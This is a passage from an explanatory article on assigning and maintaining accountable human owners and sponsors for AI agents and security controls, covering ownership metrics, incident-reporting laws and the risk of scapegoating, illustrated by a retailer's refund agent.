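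Dividing responsibility clearly among suppliers doesn't necessarily affect what a customer can claim. CoSAI mentions an airline that had to pay a customer C$812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the company's refund policy for bereaved travellers. If the refund agent makes a false promise, the customer will turn to the retailer, which may then try to recover the money from a supplier.

### The Role column that OWASP dropped

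In March 2026, the preface to OWASP's draft standard, *序文*, described a "Role" column that indicated responsibility for each requirement: D for developers or builders, V for verifiers or auditors, or both. By June, the draft tables had only a number, the text of the requirement and a level. The example requirement in OWASP's introduction to version 1.0 has the same format.

OWASP doesn't give a reason in that introduction. The March preface already excluded governance from the standard while the column was still there, so that exclusion doesn't seem to explain the change. The project may have found that the letters added little, or wanted simpler tables, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

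The retailer loses little without the column, which had no letter for the people who run a system. Somebody has to replace the agent's keys every month after launch, and that person may be neither the developer who built the agent nor the auditor who checks it. The retailer would have to add an owner to each requirement with or without the column.

### Keeping names current

The retailer can make the owner a required field, so that a control cannot be saved without one. The software should check the name against the staff directory and reject a department, a shared mailbox or someone who has left. A careless choice could still pass these checks, so the proposed owner should have to accept the duty before the entry takes effect.

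Each owner also needs a deputy with the same access and authority. Someone who spends 40 of about 260 working days on leave, on courses or ill is away 15% of the time. If a deputy is away just as often and independently, both are absent about 2.4% of the time, or six working days a year. The overlap will be larger if both take their holidays in August, so the retailer should compare their leave calendars. The matrix should state when the deputy takes over decisions during an absence and when the deputy hands them back, or two people will again each expect the other to act.

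A yearly review is too slow to catch departures. If owners leave at random times during the year, the wrong name stays on the list for six months on average. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check that companies update their contacts for regulators and police as soon as someone changes roles, even though the control requires only an annual review. The retailer can do the same for every owner by connecting its list of controls to the personnel system. When an employee resigns, the software notifies the manager, who must name a successor before the employee's last day.

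If nobody does so in time, ownership should pass to the manager automatically. This keeps the field filled, but the manager may know nothing about the control, and transfers can accumulate. In a team of ten people who own five controls each, two departures a year would leave the manager with ten more controls. The retailer can set a time limit on each automatic transfer, such as 14 days, and then refer the control to a director as an unresolved problem.

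Employees who change roles are harder to notice than those who leave, because their accounts still work. An engineer who moves from refunds to warehouse software stays in the directory and may still receive refund alerts, but no longer knows how the refund system currently works. The personnel system should start an ownership transfer when someone's team or job title changes, as well as when someone leaves.

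Some changes won't appear in personnel records, so ownership should expire every six months unless the owner confirms it. To keep owners from confirming without checking, the retailer can ask them to open the procedure, log in to the emergency stop without activating it, and confirm the deputy's name. The consequences of a missed confirmation should depend on the possible harm. Late confirmation for a style guide can wait, but if the overdue confirmation is for an agent that pays out money, the agent should lose its refund tool after a warning and a short grace period.

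The successor also needs information that a directory doesn't hold, such as a fault that appears only on busy days or a promise a supplier made by phone. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named people in banks and other financial firms answerable for particular areas, also has handover rules meant to give new managers what they need to do the job. The retailer could adopt a modest version in which the outgoing owner writes down open problems, accepted risks and overdue work, and the successor watches or runs one drill before taking over.

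### Human sponsors for agents

Agents need their own owners because they can outlast the project or employee that created them. An agent that an analyst built for a three-month trial can keep reading orders for years after the analyst leaves, because it doesn't go through the offboarding that ends an employee's access.

Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's service for giving agents their own accounts, provides for human owners and sponsors. According to Microsoft's documentation, owners handle an agent's technical administration, while sponsors answer for its purpose and decide whether it should continue to exist, without needing technical control of it. If a sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager, according to the documentation.

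Microsoft's "sponsor" role is closer than its "owner" role to the accountable person in a responsibility matrix. For the refund agent, the head of customer operations would be the sponsor and an engineer would be the technical owner. Separating the roles is useful if the sponsor can order a shutdown and an engineer carries it out at once, but it would cause harm if the sponsor had to open a ticket and wait until the next working day.

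Automatic transfer ensures that someone receives questions about an agent, but the new sponsor may never have heard of the agent and may renew its access just to avoid breaking anything. The retailer can reduce this risk by limiting an inherited agent's access after 30 days unless the new sponsor writes down what the agent is for. The service also can't assign a sponsor to an unregistered agent, so the retailer has to find such agents first.

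### Measuring ownership

The first measure is the share of controls with a current owner, and the result depends heavily on what "current" means. Suppose the retailer has 120 controls, and 114 of them have a name in the owner field. Nine of those names belong to people who have left or changed roles, and another 12 belong to people who lack the access or authority to act:

$$\frac{114}{120} = 95\% \qquad \frac{114 - 9}{120} = 87.5\% \qquad \frac{114 - 9 - 12}{120} = 77.5\%$$

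Software can calculate the first two figures from the list of controls and the staff directory. For the third, software has to check access rights, and a person has to ask whether the owner is allowed to stop the system without first getting approval. The 77.5% is the figure to report, because it counts only the owners who could deal with a failure.

CoSAI recommends measuring whether an organisation has mapped all its AI systems to the framework's layers, sorted its suppliers into categories and documented the gaps. These are sensible goals for the first month, but they only measure how complete the chart is. The retailer could map every system and still have a dozen former employees on the list.

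A second measure is the share of owners who answer a test message within a time limit suited to their duty. Whoever is on call for the emergency stop should answer within a few minutes at any hour, while the owner of the yearly policy review can have two working days. If owners answer 34 of 40 randomly timed messages within the limit, the rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 94%. This measures only whether owners can be reached, so a drill is needed to test whether they can do the task.

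The third measure is the age of the last review. The retailer should report the number of overdue controls and the age of the oldest review rather than an average, which can hide the worst cases. If 90 controls were last reviewed one month ago and ten were last reviewed three years ago, the average age is 4.5 months, which looks acceptable.

A company could get a perfect score on the first measure by making the head of security the owner of all 120 controls. The retailer should therefore also count how many controls each person owns and how many hours they have for them. An owner with 60 controls and two free hours a week can give each control about nine minutes a month. Published evidence doesn't yet show how much incidents fall when scores on these measures improve, but the measures take little effort and can help the retailer find controls without an owner before an attack.

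### What the law requires

Several laws and official codes require organisations to assign responsibility or report incidents. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff | Applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
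| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Clear responsibilities for managing that risk at all levels, with enough resources | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 20 | Management bodies of organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | Approve and oversee cyber security measures and take training, with possible liability for breaches | Applies through national laws, which were due in October 2024 |
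| Australia's policy for responsible use of AI in government | Federal agencies | An accountable owner for each AI use case that the policy covers | In effect since December 2025, with some duties phased in |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
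| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Few of these rules are likely to apply to the retailer, because its agent is probably not high-risk and the retailer doesn't develop frontier models. NIS2 could apply if the retailer also runs an online marketplace. The EU's data protection law is more likely to matter. If the agent discloses customers' addresses, the retailer generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

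The Australian policy comes closest to the rule that each system should have one accountable owner. The EU rules on AI require clear responsibilities but let the company decide how to divide them. NIS2 places its duty on a management body, which is a group, so a board still needs to name one person to prepare its decisions and follow up on them.

In practice, a company needs an owner to meet the reporting deadlines, even though the rules don't explicitly require one. A company that learns of an incident at 6 p.m. on Friday and has 72 hours to report it must report it by 6 p.m. on Monday, so it can't wait for a lawyer who returns on Tuesday. OpenAI took 29 days to contact Services Australia, which would have exceeded both American limits, although an intrusion into a statistics portal might not count as a critical safety incident under either law.

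The procedure should allow its owner to send a first report with incomplete facts and correct it later. It should also define when the reporting period starts. If the period starts only after management has confirmed an incident, a company can meet its internal deadline by taking longer to confirm.

### The risk of creating scapegoats

Critics object that naming an owner gives a company someone to blame. The head of customer operations could lose their job over wrongful refunds even if the board had refused to pay for better filters. Owners who expect this have a reason to hide errors, and capable people may refuse the role. Two legal cases against American security chiefs made this worry more concrete.

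In 2016, attackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged for the company to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security at the time. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

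The software company SolarWinds discovered in 2020 that attackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Tim Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

Sullivan was convicted of concealment, and the SEC's SolarWinds case concerned public statements, so neither case was brought merely because someone owned a control that failed. Owners still have reason to be cautious, because Brown spent about two years defending himself against claims that ended without a finding against him, and the SEC used frank internal messages about weaknesses as evidence. An engineer who knows this may hesitate to write "our remote access isn't secure", even though the company needs that information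 to fix the problem.

Research in hospitals also suggests that fear can keep people from reporting errors. In a study of eight hospital units published in 1996, Amy Edmondson found that those with better leadership had more recorded medication errors. She attributed this to nurses in those units feeling safer reporting mistakes. The sample was small, and other differences between the units could explain the result. Still, the study is a good reason not to judge an owner by the number of reported failures, which may rise because people have become more honest.

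Many software companies answer this objection with blameless incident reviews, which Google's engineers describe in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. A review establishes what happened and why each person's actions made sense given the information they had, without treating any individual as the cause. It then produces a list of repairs with an owner for each, so a company can assign responsibility for the repairs without blaming anyone for the incident.

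At the retailer, such a review might trace the duty engineer's 20-minute delay in halting refunds to two causes: the alert looked like the 500 false ones that arrive every day, and the engineer had been criticised the month before for interrupting sales. The repairs would then go to the detector's owner and the manager who had criticised the engineer, because retraining the engineer would leave both causes in place.

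A review can't be blameless in every case. If someone deletes logs to hide a mistake, the retailer has to treat it as misconduct, or honest colleagues will lose trust in the process. A separate team should investigate, because people won't speak openly in a review that may lead to their dismissal. The retailer also can't promise that a court or regulator will never see what people say in a review.

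The Senior Managers Regime has tested personal accountability on a larger scale since it began for UK banks in 2016. To hold a senior manager liable for a breach in their area, a regulator has to show both that the breach occurred and that the manager failed to take the steps a reasonable person in that position would have taken.

One case under the regime closely resembles the retailer's situation. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customer accounts to a new system run by a supplier, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that enforce the regime, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier properly. He was accountable for how the bank supervised the supplier, which he could influence without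 doing the supplier's work himself. The head of customer operations would similarly be accountable for checking the model provider's promises, but not for every fault in the model.

The PRA's own 2020 evaluation of the regime was favourable, with about 95% of surveyed firms reporting a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence that the regime reduced failures, because the firms were answering a regulator with power over them, their opinions about behaviour don't measure losses or misconduct, and there was no comparable group of banks outside the regime. The result does make it less likely that personal accountability had made the firms' work unmanageable, although the UK government and regulators proposed reducing the regime's administrative burden in 2025.

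These cases suggest terms that the retailer can put in writing before anyone accepts a duty. The head of customer operations would answer for steps within their control, such as keeping the rota full, running the drills and reporting problems within a day. They wouldn't face a penalty for a loss that occurred despite those steps, or for stopping refunds over an alarm that proved false. If they ask for a €200,000 filter and the finance director refuses, the finance director should sign the refusal and own the remaining risk.
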